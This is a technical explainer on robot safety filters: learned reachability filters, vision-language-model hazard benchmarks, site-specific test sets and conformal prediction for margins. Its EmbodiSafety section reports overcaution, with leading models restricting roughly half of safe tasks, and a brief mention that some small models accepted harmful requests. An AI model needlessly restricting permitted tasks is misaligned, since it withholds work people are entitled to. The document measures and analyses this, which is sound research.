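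Label errors reach the filter through the classifier, and the equation for V then spreads them to earlier states. Suppose a labeller overlooks small spills and calls state C safe, so that ℓ(C) = 1. If the sweets then stay on the table, V(C) is also 1, V(B) rises from −1 to 0.5, and the filter permits the yank. A false failure label spreads too, since every state from which the robot can't avoid the mislabelled one becomes forbidden.

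Random labelling mistakes do less damage than systematic ones, because the classifier can average them out over many similar images. More data doesn't remove systematic mistakes. Calibration doesn't either if the same VLM labelled the calibration images, because the threshold then limits how often the filter misses failures the VLM labelled, rather than actual failures. People should therefore label the calibration set even if a VLM labels the training images.

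### Graded risk from videos of people

A cup is somewhat risky 40 cm from a laptop and very risky at 10 cm, a difference that a yes-or-no label can't represent. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) estimate how risk changes with distance from safe behaviour alone. They recorded seven short videos of a person moving objects around other objects on a table, and measured how often the held object came within each distance of the one it had to avoid. For general knowledge, they had a language model rate about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

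The two sources combine into a score called viability, which is high when a distance is safe:

v(d) = P(distance below d | safe) × P(safe)

The first factor comes from the videos and the second from the language model. A low rating alone would forbid a pair at any distance, so the program replaces P(safe) with 1 − e^(−0.5d)(1 − P(safe)), which rises with the distance d in metres.

Suppose P(safe) is 0.2 for a cup and a laptop. If the cup was within 0.30 m of the laptop in 10% of the safe frames, v is 0.10 × 0.31 = 0.03. If it was within 0.50 m in 40% of them, v is 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.15. The researchers' threshold is 0.1, so the required distance is between 0.30 m and 0.50 m. A trajectory planner then keeps the arm at least that far away. The same distance could be the margin in a hand-written distance barrier, and the filter's usual proof would then apply.

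In 16 robot experiments, 14 people ranked the risk field's motions by risk against those of two learned policies and a human operator. The risk field came first in 134 of 224 rankings, the human in 62 and the two learned policies in a combined 27. In two scenes, its output also matched people's judgments of which of several recorded movements were the most and least risky, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 gave inconsistent answers. The risk field had an advantage in that comparison because it received 20 frames of each movement, while the VLMs received two.

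The score can rank risks, but it isn't the probability of an accident. Calculating that probability would require data on unsafe distances, which the method avoids collecting. The videos also can't show why a person kept away. The system learns the same margin from someone who takes a wide path around a vase for comfort as from someone who is afraid of breaking it.

### Learned filters and hand-written barriers

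| | Hand-written barrier | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Limits on quantities the robot can measure | Failures that a labeller can recognise in the recorded data |
| Data | A map of the scene and a few chosen numbers | 1,300 recordings, including 150 spills, for one kind of bag |
| A new rule | A new region or number | New labels and training, unless the filter accepts images or sentences |
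| How engineers check it | Inspect the formula and prove its properties | Test on held-out images and replayed failures |

The proof for a reachability filter requires known dynamics, a well-specified failure set, a complete state and an exact V. A latent filter approximates all four. Two situations with different outcomes can share one latent state, as in the maze, and then no function of that state can be right about both. Nakamura and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee for LatentSafe. Mootz and colleagues point out that a certificate for the latent system applies to the real one only with extra margins to cover errors in the predicted dynamics and differences in safety among situations that share a latent state. Calculating those margins requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have.

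The approximation of V causes a further error even if everything else is perfect. To make the learning converge, the researchers give the future slightly less weight at each step, through a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) }

Suppose ℓ is 0.5 in every state until an unavoidable spill N steps later, where V is −1. Then V is 0.5 − 1.5γ^N at the start. With γ = 0.95, V is positive when the spill is 22 or more steps away (about 1.5 seconds at 15 updates a second), even though the robot can no longer prevent it. If the filter intervenes when V falls to 0.3 instead of zero, it acts 39 steps before the spill. A γ closer to 1 reduces the error but makes learning harder.

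A rough formula may be enough for many hazards. A rule that keeps the bag's opening facing upwards and limits the arm's acceleration would prevent many spills without training data, though it would also forbid some harmless movements. Where a learned filter is necessary, designers can pass its output through a CBF filter for collisions and speed, so that the proof for those limits still holds. The CBF filter may change a command that was meant to prevent a spill, so designers should test the robot with both filters running.

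## Measuring how often vision-language models miss or misplace hazards

A filter's safety proof doesn't cover hazards that the VLM misses, so anyone who relies on the system needs to know how often it misses them. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because different VLM errors affect the filter in different ways.

| Error | With the cup and the laptop | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The model calls the pair harmless | No constraint exists, and the cup may pass over the keyboard |
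| False constraint | The model forbids water above a wooden table | The arm takes a detour or finds no path |
| Right hazard, wrong object | The rule for the laptop attaches to a book beside it | The cup avoids the book and may pass over the laptop |
| Wrong spatial relation | "Under" replaces "above" | The region lies beneath the laptop, where the cup would never go |
| Wrong number | The margin is 0.10 m, but water can splash 0.28 m | The filter stops the cup too late |
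| Unstable answer | "Unsafe" from one camera angle, "safe" from another | The constraint appears and disappears as the robot moves |

If the model names the wrong object or relation, the safety filter leaves the real hazard unguarded and blocks harmless space. For a hazard involving water and electronics, a test that checks only whether the model mentioned both would mark such an answer correct.

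The rate of false constraints also needs a clear denominator. In a room with 10 hazardous pairs of objects and 200 harmless ones, a model that misses 10% of the hazards and flags 10% of the harmless pairs would create 9 correct constraints and 20 false ones. Its false alarm rate would be 10%, but 69% of its constraints would be false. Unlike the false alarm rate, the share of constraints that are false depends on how common hazards are at the site.

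### Danger in text, video and images

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark of Sermanet and colleagues. Generative models turned hospital injury reports and safety rules for robots into the benchmark's short texts, videos and images. Five people labelled each text scenario and each video. In one text scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model being tested picks the most likely injury from four choices.

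| Task | Sample | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from a text | 319 scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 287 videos | 27 points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points lower for GPT-5 |
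| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | The same videos | Within 0.5 seconds in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point to objects the robot may handle under a given rule | 164 images | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models had a lot of knowledge about injuries but were much worse at applying it to camera images. The image task is closest to what a filter needs because its answer includes a location. A typical rule is that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model has to judge weights from appearance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 most often violated rules about the gripper's shape and type.

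The benchmark barely tests for false constraints. Human raters judged that only 6 of the 319 text scenarios carried no risk of injury. Every image contained at least one forbidden object, and the violation rate counted only points placed on forbidden objects, so a model that never pointed at anything would have scored perfectly. The researchers also discarded items the raters disagreed on, which probably made the test easier than a real home would be.

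Robotics models have improved since then. Hansen and Xu (2026) announce in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It can also find the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.30 m/s covers 29 cm in that time. Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop when a person comes near is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

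### Misses and needless restrictions in newer models

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight frames, all taken from generated videos. In the single-image tasks, the model must choose whether to proceed, proceed under constraints, ask a question or refuse. It must then name the risk and the next action, and list any constraints. An answer is fully correct only if every applicable part passes.

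The table gives results for single images. A model omitted a precaution if it simply proceeded when it should have refused, asked or added constraints. It restricted a safe task if it did anything other than proceed.

| Model | Precaution omitted | Safe task restricted | Fully correct when constraints were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
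| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 52.7% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% | 23.5% |

The large commercial models seldom ignored a danger, but they restricted roughly half of the safe tasks. Ambiguous labels can't explain much of this, because when three other experts reviewed a sample, they accepted more than one response for only 4% of the safe tasks.

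The first column understates the misses that matter to a filter because it doesn't count a model as omitting a precaution if the model added constraints but listed the wrong ones. The last column includes those cases, and even the best model got fewer than half of them fully right. The scoring was also lenient, since a list passed if it covered at least half of the reference constraints. A model could forbid the cup above the laptop but not above the phone beside it, and still pass.

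Training changed the balance between omitted precautions and unnecessary restrictions. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on about 40,000 examples. On single images, it then omitted about as many precautions as GPT-6 Astra and restricted far fewer safe tasks. On sequences, the same trained model never omitted a precaution but restricted 72% of safe tasks, a problem that a designer would miss by measuring only missed hazards.

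### Object relations in simulated homes

Other benchmarks let the model choose the actions of a simulated robot. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which has 750 tasks in ten hazard categories, found that agents struggled to reject hazardous tasks, and that a better language model improved planning but hardly improved safety awareness. Large models have since become much better at refusing harmful requests. In the single-image part of EmbodiSafety, the six commercial models each agreed to at most 0.7% of harmful requests, though two of the small open models agreed to about a quarter.

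Most household hazards arise during harmless requests. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents on these hazards in 161 interactive scenarios with 388 safety risks, which can emerge from the agent's own actions. The researchers concluded that agents failed mainly because they did not notice the risks. Prompting for safety reasoning made the agents safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on risks that come from how objects are arranged. If a glass stands on a book, for example, the robot should move the glass before it moves the book. The benchmark has 248 relational tasks, which involve support, containment or proximity, and 259 control tasks without these relations. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of the relational tasks but completed only 40% safely, so almost half of the tasks it completed included a safety violation.

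| GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 79% | 49% | 62% |
| Support, control tasks | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| Proximity | 53% | 37% | 70% |
| Proximity, control tasks | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the relational tasks were also harder to complete. However, the controls were not always easier to complete safely. For containment, GPT-5.4 safely completed 34% of the relational tasks but only 3% of the controls, which carried other risks that it handled badly.

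The agents received a list of the relevant objects, so they didn't have to find them in the image. Much of the difficulty was in recognizing that an ordinary action was premature. A filter with a rule for each pair of objects could fail in the same way, because "do not move the book" is correct only while a glass is on it.

### Distance on real robots

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on recordings from real mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. The models labelled 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In all 96 combinations of model, input and number of past frames, the model recognised at most 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The best accuracy from camera images was 73.4%, while always answering "safe" would have reached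 71.6%.

Part of this failure may come from a mismatch between the labels and the prompt. The researchers labelled a frame unsafe when a person or obstacle was closer than 0.35 to 0.6 m, depending on the dataset, but their prompt described unsafe situations only in words such as "extreme proximity", so as not to reveal how they had labelled the frames. When they added distance and motion readings to the longest image history, the best classifier, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised 50% of the potentially unsafe frames instead of 31%, but still missed almost all the unsafe ones. These results support the design of Brunke and colleagues' system, where the model names the rule and depth measurements supply the distances.

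The models did better at giving advance warning. InternVL, with six frames of history, labelled the situation as potentially unsafe before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. However, Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as useful only if the robot still had time to stop and the warning came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. At best, 19 of 86 warnings (22%) met this standard.

That standard is too strict for a filter, since a constraint can be in place long before the robot needs it. If early warnings count as successes, the configuration with 19 useful warnings warned in time for 68 events, or 79%. But a model that warned constantly would score even higher on this measure. The same configuration classified only 66% of frames correctly, so many of its warnings were probably false. None of the warnings included the hazard's location.

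### Negation, invented details and unstable answers

A model that misreads a "not" can reverse the meaning of a safety rule. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, a robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the model is asked to point to the items that meet this constraint. In its written reasoning, the model said it was asked for items that violate the constraint, and it pointed to a glowing, smoking section of rope. After training on 200 examples that required judging each object in turn, the model handled this image correctly. It also listed every object as permitted or forbidden before answering, so a program could have checked the final answer against the list.

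Models can also describe things that the image doesn't show. Language models helped write EmbodiSafety's reference answers, and reviewers checking those answers deleted a claim that a blue flame was visible under a pan. The pan hid the place where the flame would have been. The pan was hot anyway, but a robot that assumes a flame under every pan will create false constraints when the stove is off.

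A model may identify a hazard without using the image. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the written instructions for the single-image tasks, it got 32.3% of them fully correct, compared with 50.3% when it also had the images. For example, a model could guess the likely danger from an instruction to carry water to a desk. On a real robot, that guess would be wrong if the desk were empty, and it would miss anything unusual on the desk.

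Small changes in the input can change a model's answers. In the mobile robot recordings, with the same scenes and instructions, InternVL's accuracy on camera images was 66% with 2 frames of history, 50% with 10, 64% with 14 and 49% with 18. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of unsafe actions in household videos, found that five frames a second worked best, because slower sampling missed brief hazards and faster sampling added noise. In SafeRelBench, adding explicit safety tips to the prompt made some models safer, but the effect varied between models, and the tips sometimes reduced task completion. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the prompt, frame rate and history length used in the test.

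### Errors that have fallen and errors that persist

EmbodiSafety tested several generations of models on the same tasks, so its scores can show a trend, whereas scores from different benchmarks can't because their tasks differ. On single images, the share of fully correct answers rose from 48.5% for GPT-5.5 to 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The content of the constraints improved most. When these models correctly chose to add constraints, their lists covered at least half of the reference constraints in 66%, 70% and 78% of cases, respectively.

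The rate of omitted precautions did not decline. On single images, it was 5.7%, 5.7% and 6.5%. On sequences, it rose from 1.8% to 4.2% and then 7.0%, while the share of safe tasks restricted went from 37% to 40% and then down to 26%. The newest of the three was less cautious overall, so it restricted fewer safe tasks but omitted more precautions. Among the Gemini models, 3.8 Flash likewise restricted far fewer safe tasks than 2.5 Pro on single images but omitted more precautions. An upgrade can therefore make a robot more useful while leaving more hazards without a constraint.

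### From a correct judgement to a working constraint

Most of these scores measure a judgement, whereas a filter needs a region in the right place before the robot arrives. Suppose a test contains 200 hazards and the model identifies the danger in 190. It attaches the rule to the right object in 182 cases, and in 175 of those it also selects the right relation. The resulting region covers the whole danger in 165 cases, and in 155 of those it exists before the robot arrives. The judgement score is 95%, but the robot has no working constraint for 45 hazards, or 22.5%.

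The images are another limitation. Generated scenes let researchers test accidents that are too dangerous to stage, but Cui and colleagues discarded frames in which important objects were blurred or hidden. A robot's camera routinely produces such frames, often because its arm is in the way. *TSHA* (2026) includes photographs from the internet and newly recorded images and videos of indoor scenes to better represent real homes. It criticises earlier benchmarks for covering only a few predefined types of hazard.

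Public benchmarks are still useful for ruling out weak models. A model that omits two thirds of the necessary precautions on clear images won't become reliable on a moving robot. But a good score doesn't show that a model will be reliable on a robot at a particular site, so each site needs its own test.

### Building a test set for one site

Scene labellers first need a shared definition of a hazard. ISO 12100, a general safety standard for machinery, separates a hazard, such as a hot surface, from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this distinction to robots. A hot pan at the back of a closed kitchen is a hazard, and the robot creates a hazardous situation when it carries the pan past someone. For a semantic filter, labellers should extend the distinction to valuable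 objects and count a laptop as exposed when water can reach it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording who or what could be harmed, what would trigger the harm, which signals would reveal it and how severe it could be. A test of the filter also needs the spatial relation, the region the constraint must cover and the latest time the constraint would still help. Labellers can mark the region on the robot's depth images. Without the marked region, evaluators cannot tell a correct constraint from one placed on the wrong object.

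The ordinary part of the test set should consist of images taken by the robot's own cameras at random times during normal work. It should include scenes with no hazards, because false constraints can only show up there, and it should keep the blurred and partly hidden views. The developers should tune the prompt on other scenes, or the results will look too good.

At least three people should label every scene separately, without seeing the model's answers. A majority vote would discard a hazard that only one person recognised, such as a hearing aid on the table, so it is better to discuss every hazard that anyone named and record unresolved cases as a separate group. Even careful labels contain errors. When three new experts relabelled 320 of EmbodiSafety's tasks, their majority choice matched the reference for 94.0% of the single images and 91.7% of the sequences. The best models omit precautions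 about as often as the experts' choices differed from the reference, so the small differences between those models may partly reflect the labels.

A model being tested should have no part in the labelling. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra but also used it to help check their annotations, which could have biased the results in its favour. Claude Opus 5.5 still came first, although it had no part in checking the annotations.

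Rare hazards need purpose-built test scenes, since random sampling may never include a knife beside a child's hand. Staff and accident records can suggest what to include, and a team can stage many of the scenes with props such as a blunt replica knife, a doll and a switched-off laptop. It helps to build the scenes in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer, such as whether a cup has its lid on. Sermanet and colleagues did something similar with text by having a language model add a statement that reversed the correct answer. A team can also photograph each scene from several angles, reword each question, swap "may" for "must not", and ask about objects that aren't there. Any change of answer that the scene or question doesn't justify counts as an error.

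A team should report results for ordinary and staged scenes separately. Suppose a model misses 3 of 300 ordinary hazards (1%) and 12 of 60 staged ones (20%). The combined miss rate of 4.2% overstates the rate in daily work and understates the rate for rare hazards, which may include the most severe ones. The team should also report false constraints separately for each type of scene, both as a share of harmless pairs and as a number per scene.

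### How many hazards are enough

A model can detect every hazard in a test and still have a nonzero miss rate. If its true miss rate is p and misses are independent, the probability that it detects all n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 0.05, so a test of 300 hazards with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n.

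| Hazards tested, none missed | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two misses raise it to about 2.1%. Brunke and colleagues' benchmark has just over 50 constraints, so even a perfect result there would have been compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. The rule also applies to each type of hazard separately. If 30 of the 300 hazards in a test involve knives, the test can rule out a miss rate for knives only if that rate is above about 10%.

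A 1% miss rate can still be too high. If a robot meets 20 hazards a day, one will lack a constraint about every five days. Most of these misses will do no harm, because harm also requires the nominal policy to move the robot into the danger. But for boiling water or a blade, the team may need a much larger test or a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The 34,912 frames in the mobile robot recordings contained only 86 unsafe events, and successive frames of one event are nearly identical. Hazards in the same kitchen also resemble each other. If 300 hazards come from 10 kitchens with 30 in each, and the correlation between misses within a kitchen is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 300/(1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent hazards. A result with no misses is then still consistent with a miss rate of almost 4%. Adding ten more kitchens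 would improve the test more than adding 30 more hazards in each of the first ten.

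## Setting safety margins with conformal prediction

A team can use a system's measured errors on held-out scenes to set the filter's margins. The usual method is conformal prediction, which turns those errors into a margin or threshold that fails in new scenes at no more than a chosen rate, such as 5%, provided that the new scenes resemble the tested ones.

### Why confidence is not an error rate

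A VLM that says it is "90% sure" need not be right nine times out of ten, so widening the margin when the model says it is unsure would be simpler than conformal prediction but may be unreliable. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the confidence that two small models stated was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers scored up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can read these probabilities in open models but often not in commercial ones. Training can bring stated confidence closer to a model's accuracy, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this did not make the confidence depend more on the image.

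A margin based on confidence can also be smallest where the robot most needs it, because nearby objects are often the easiest to recognise. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which the closest and most safety-critical type of object would have received the smallest buffer. A detector also gives no confidence score for an object it misses, so its scores don't measure its miss rate, as *SAFARI* (2026) points out.

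### From 199 held-out scenes to a margin

Split conformal prediction works even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because it relies on errors that people have measured. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong the system was in a scene. For the laptop, this can be the farthest that the real laptop extends beyond the mapped one.
2. Compute the score in n held-out scenes that nobody used for training or tuning.
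3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the permitted error rate.
4. Add that value to the margin in every new scene.

For example, with 199 held-out scenes and a 5% error rate, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 3.5 cm, the forbidden distance around the laptop's centre grows from 0.20 to 0.235 m. For a cup 0.30 m from the centre, h falls from 0.10 to 0.065 m. With α = 2 per second, the permitted approach speed drops from 0.20 to 0.13 m/s.

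Conformal prediction guarantees that the error in a new scene stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new scene is drawn the same way as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking of all 200 errors. It is therefore among the 190 smallest with probability 190/200, or 95%. This holds regardless of how good the model is or how its errors are distributed, though a worse model gets a larger margin.

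The condition that the new scene is drawn in the same way as the held-out scenes is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the held-out scenes and the new one must be equally likely.

Lower error rates require more scenes. If k is larger than n, no finite margin has the guarantee, so a 5% error rate requires at least 19 scenes, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the regions around people at 99.99%, which requires at least 9,999 scores. Its regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the constant-velocity model in ISO 13855, a machinery safety standard.

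The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A particular set of 199 scenes may be unusually easy, and there is about a 1% chance that the true error rate exceeds 9%. If the team takes the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th, it can be 99% sure that the true rate is at most 5%, but the margin will be larger.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used this stricter form to calibrate an obstacle detector for a four-legged robot. For each simulated room, they calculated how much margin the detector's boxes needed on every side to enclose all the chairs from every position the planner might use. At a 15% error rate, the margin was 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m when they calibrated for the average position instead of the worst one.

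In 30 real layouts, the robot with the 0.73 m margin stayed safe in 90% of trials. With the 0.02 m margin, it mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With only a single view, the larger margin would block most rooms, so the robot treated a space as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from all its views covered it. The guarantee still holds because it covers all positions at once.

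*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a safety controller that applies a similar margin directly by multiplying the axes of each obstacle's ellipsoid by a calibrated factor.

### Keeping every plausible answer

When the possible error is a wrong answer rather than a distance, conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at the chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied this method to language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes several possible next steps as multiple-choice options and assigns each a probability. KnowNo is calibrated on 400 held-out scenarios, where the score is one minus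 the probability of the correct option. The resulting threshold determines which options stay in the set. The robot carries out the option if only one is left and asks a person if several are left.

In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the arm's execution of it. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. In a test of planning alone, GPT-3.5 also reached 87%, but it needed help in 86% of cases and favoured certain option letters regardless of the options' content.

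A safety filter can often enforce every plausible constraint at once instead of asking for help. Suppose a team collects 199 held-out examples of real hazards and scores each one as one minus the probability the model gives to "unsafe". If the 190th smallest score is 0.88, the program creates a constraint whenever the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 12%. It will miss at most 5% of hazards drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. But if 30 of the 200 harmless pairs on a table also reach 12%, the arm has to work around 30 false constraints.

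The calibration set in this example contains only hazards. If it also contained harmless pairs, the system could meet the 5% target by judging those correctly while missing many hazards. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) likewise calibrates its classifier only on examples that violate the constraint. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calibrates safe and unsafe situations separately and adapts the threshold based on similar situations. It also trains a small classifier on the VLM's internal state, because the probabilities of the answers "safe" and "unsafe" did not capture all the safety information in the model.

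An obstacle's label can also determine how far away the robot must stay. In *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a mobile robot has a list of clearances, such as 0.5 m for a table and none for a sofa. If both labels are plausible for an obstacle, the robot stays 0.5 m away. The researchers tested this in 2,195 simulated episodes, stopping an episode as soon as the robot entered a safety zone.

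| Clearance | Entered a safety zone | Reached all targets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond collision avoidance | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| For the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Largest among the plausible labels | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest on the list, for every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Keeping all plausible labels reduced violations by about a quarter compared with using only the most likely label, but the robot reached its targets less often because the zones blocked doorways and corridors. In 30 trials with a real four-legged robot, the most likely label was correct 58% of the time, and the set of plausible labels contained the correct one 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot still entered a safety zone in 17% of trials. The 90% target applies to individual steps, and each trial contains many steps.

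CoSMO's list starts empty, and a stronger model adds each type of hazard after the robot first encounters it. Until then, the robot keeps no semantic clearance from that type of object, and the guarantee does not apply. The researchers chose the 0.5 m clearance for a table themselves, so calibration can't show whether it is right. The earlier *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) used a fixed list of labels. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues added labels to such a system during operation, its coverage fell from 100% with one label to 0% with four, because each new label changed the probabilities of the others.

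The same method can be applied to translated rules. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang et al., 2025) builds a temporal logic formula one piece at a time. GPT-4o proposes each piece ten times, and the share of times it gives an answer serves as its confidence in that answer. If several pieces are plausible, DeepSeek-V3 answers too, and the program keeps only the pieces that are plausible for both models. If more than one is left, it asks the user. With a 99% target, 99.2% of the formulas were correct, and the user had to help with 4% of them, compared with 36.5% without the second model. When the program always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer, 87.4% of the formulas were correct.

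### Limiting the share of missed hazards

A scene may contain ten hazards, and missing one is much less serious than missing all ten. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from yes-or-no errors to losses such as the share of hazards in a scene that have no constraint. Let λ be a setting for caution, so that a higher λ makes the program create constraints at lower probabilities. Let R(λ) be the average loss over n held-out scenes. The team chooses the least cautious λ that satisfies

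n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The second term allows for the new scene, where the loss could be as high as 1. With 199 held-out scenes and ε = 5%, the share of hazards the model misses may average at most 4.5% across those scenes. The expected share of missed hazards in a new scene is then at most 5%.

The rule works only if more caution never increases the loss. This is true of missed hazards, since lowering the threshold only adds constraints. It may not be true if the loss measures what the arm does. Enough false constraints can leave the quadratic program without a solution, and a filter that then relaxes its constraints may let the cup move closer to the laptop. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces the loss at each setting with the worst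 loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This makes the system more cautious than necessary, and sometimes no setting will meet the target.

Undetected objects need special care because they have no probability to compare with a threshold. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector's guarantee accounts for missed objects only if the team calibrates the threshold for accepting a detection against the share of objects found, or enlarges the accepted boxes until they cover the missed objects too. Methods that measure only the boxes matched to real objects ignore misses. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates in sequence because a detector must select boxes before it places and labels them.

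In the laptop example, the team should count an undetected laptop as an infinite position error. If the detector misses the laptop in 9 of the 199 scenes, the 190th smallest error is still finite. If it misses the laptop in 10, that error is infinite, so no margin can achieve a 5% error rate and the team needs a better detector.

Risk control can also determine when to reject a translated rule. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has one language model translate each formula back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. It also checks whether repeated translations agree. In one test, GPT-5.2 mistranslated nearly half the instructions. When the researchers limited wrong accepted formulas to 10% of all instructions, the system accepted about 35% of the translations. Up to 29% of the accepted formulas could therefore still be wrong, and this figure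 matters more for a safety filter than the 10% limit.

### A new building

The conformal guarantee does not cover a kitchen with glass tables and dim lighting if the calibration scenes were 199 bright offices. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their translator on kinds of tasks missing from the calibration set, such as communication between robots. Only 79.5% of the formulas were correct, against a target of 95%. The system asked for help with 3.5% of them, so a user would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

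*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the distance is 0.10, a 95% guarantee still ensures at least 85% coverage. But measuring the distance requires labelled scenes from the new building, and a team with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

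Easier repairs rely on further assumptions. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) train a model to generate synthetic calibration data for a condition that the robot can observe, such as traffic density. The margin depends on how realistic the synthetic data are. They tested the method in simulation.

Wang, Luo and colleagues instead reject instructions that look unlike the calibration set. When they calibrated on moderately complex instructions and tested on harder ones, this filter lowered the rate of accepted wrong formulas from 12.3% to 7.6% but rejected a quarter of the instructions. When they calibrated on the hardest instructions and tested on moderately complex ones, the filter rejected almost none of them and the rate stayed at 15.1%.

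CoSMO keeps recalibrating while the robot moves, using labels that a stronger model supplies after a short delay. With a 10% target miss rate, each miss shifts the setting towards caution nine times as far as each success shifts it back, so over time about one step in ten is a miss. This rate holds even if the scenes change, apart from an allowance for changes that occur before the labels arrive. However, the rate is a long-run average, and the robot detects each miss only after it happens. The researchers also query the stronger model at every step, which takes a lot of computation, and the proof assumes that its labels are correct. When they replaced perfect labels with those of a real detector, the share of simulated episodes that ended in a safety zone rose from 9.8% to 10.5%.

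### Repeated frames from one scene

Because frames from one kitchen are not independent, a team should compute a single score for each scene or task. Ren and colleagues score each task by the lowest probability the model gives to a correct option at any step, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does the same for a VLM that checks a robot's actions. Scoring the whole task also prevents errors from adding up unnoticed across steps. If a robot makes 20 independent decisions and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right in only 36% of tasks.

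The cost is that calibration takes many more kitchens, and using the worst score in each one leads to a larger margin.

### A filter that changes what the camera sees

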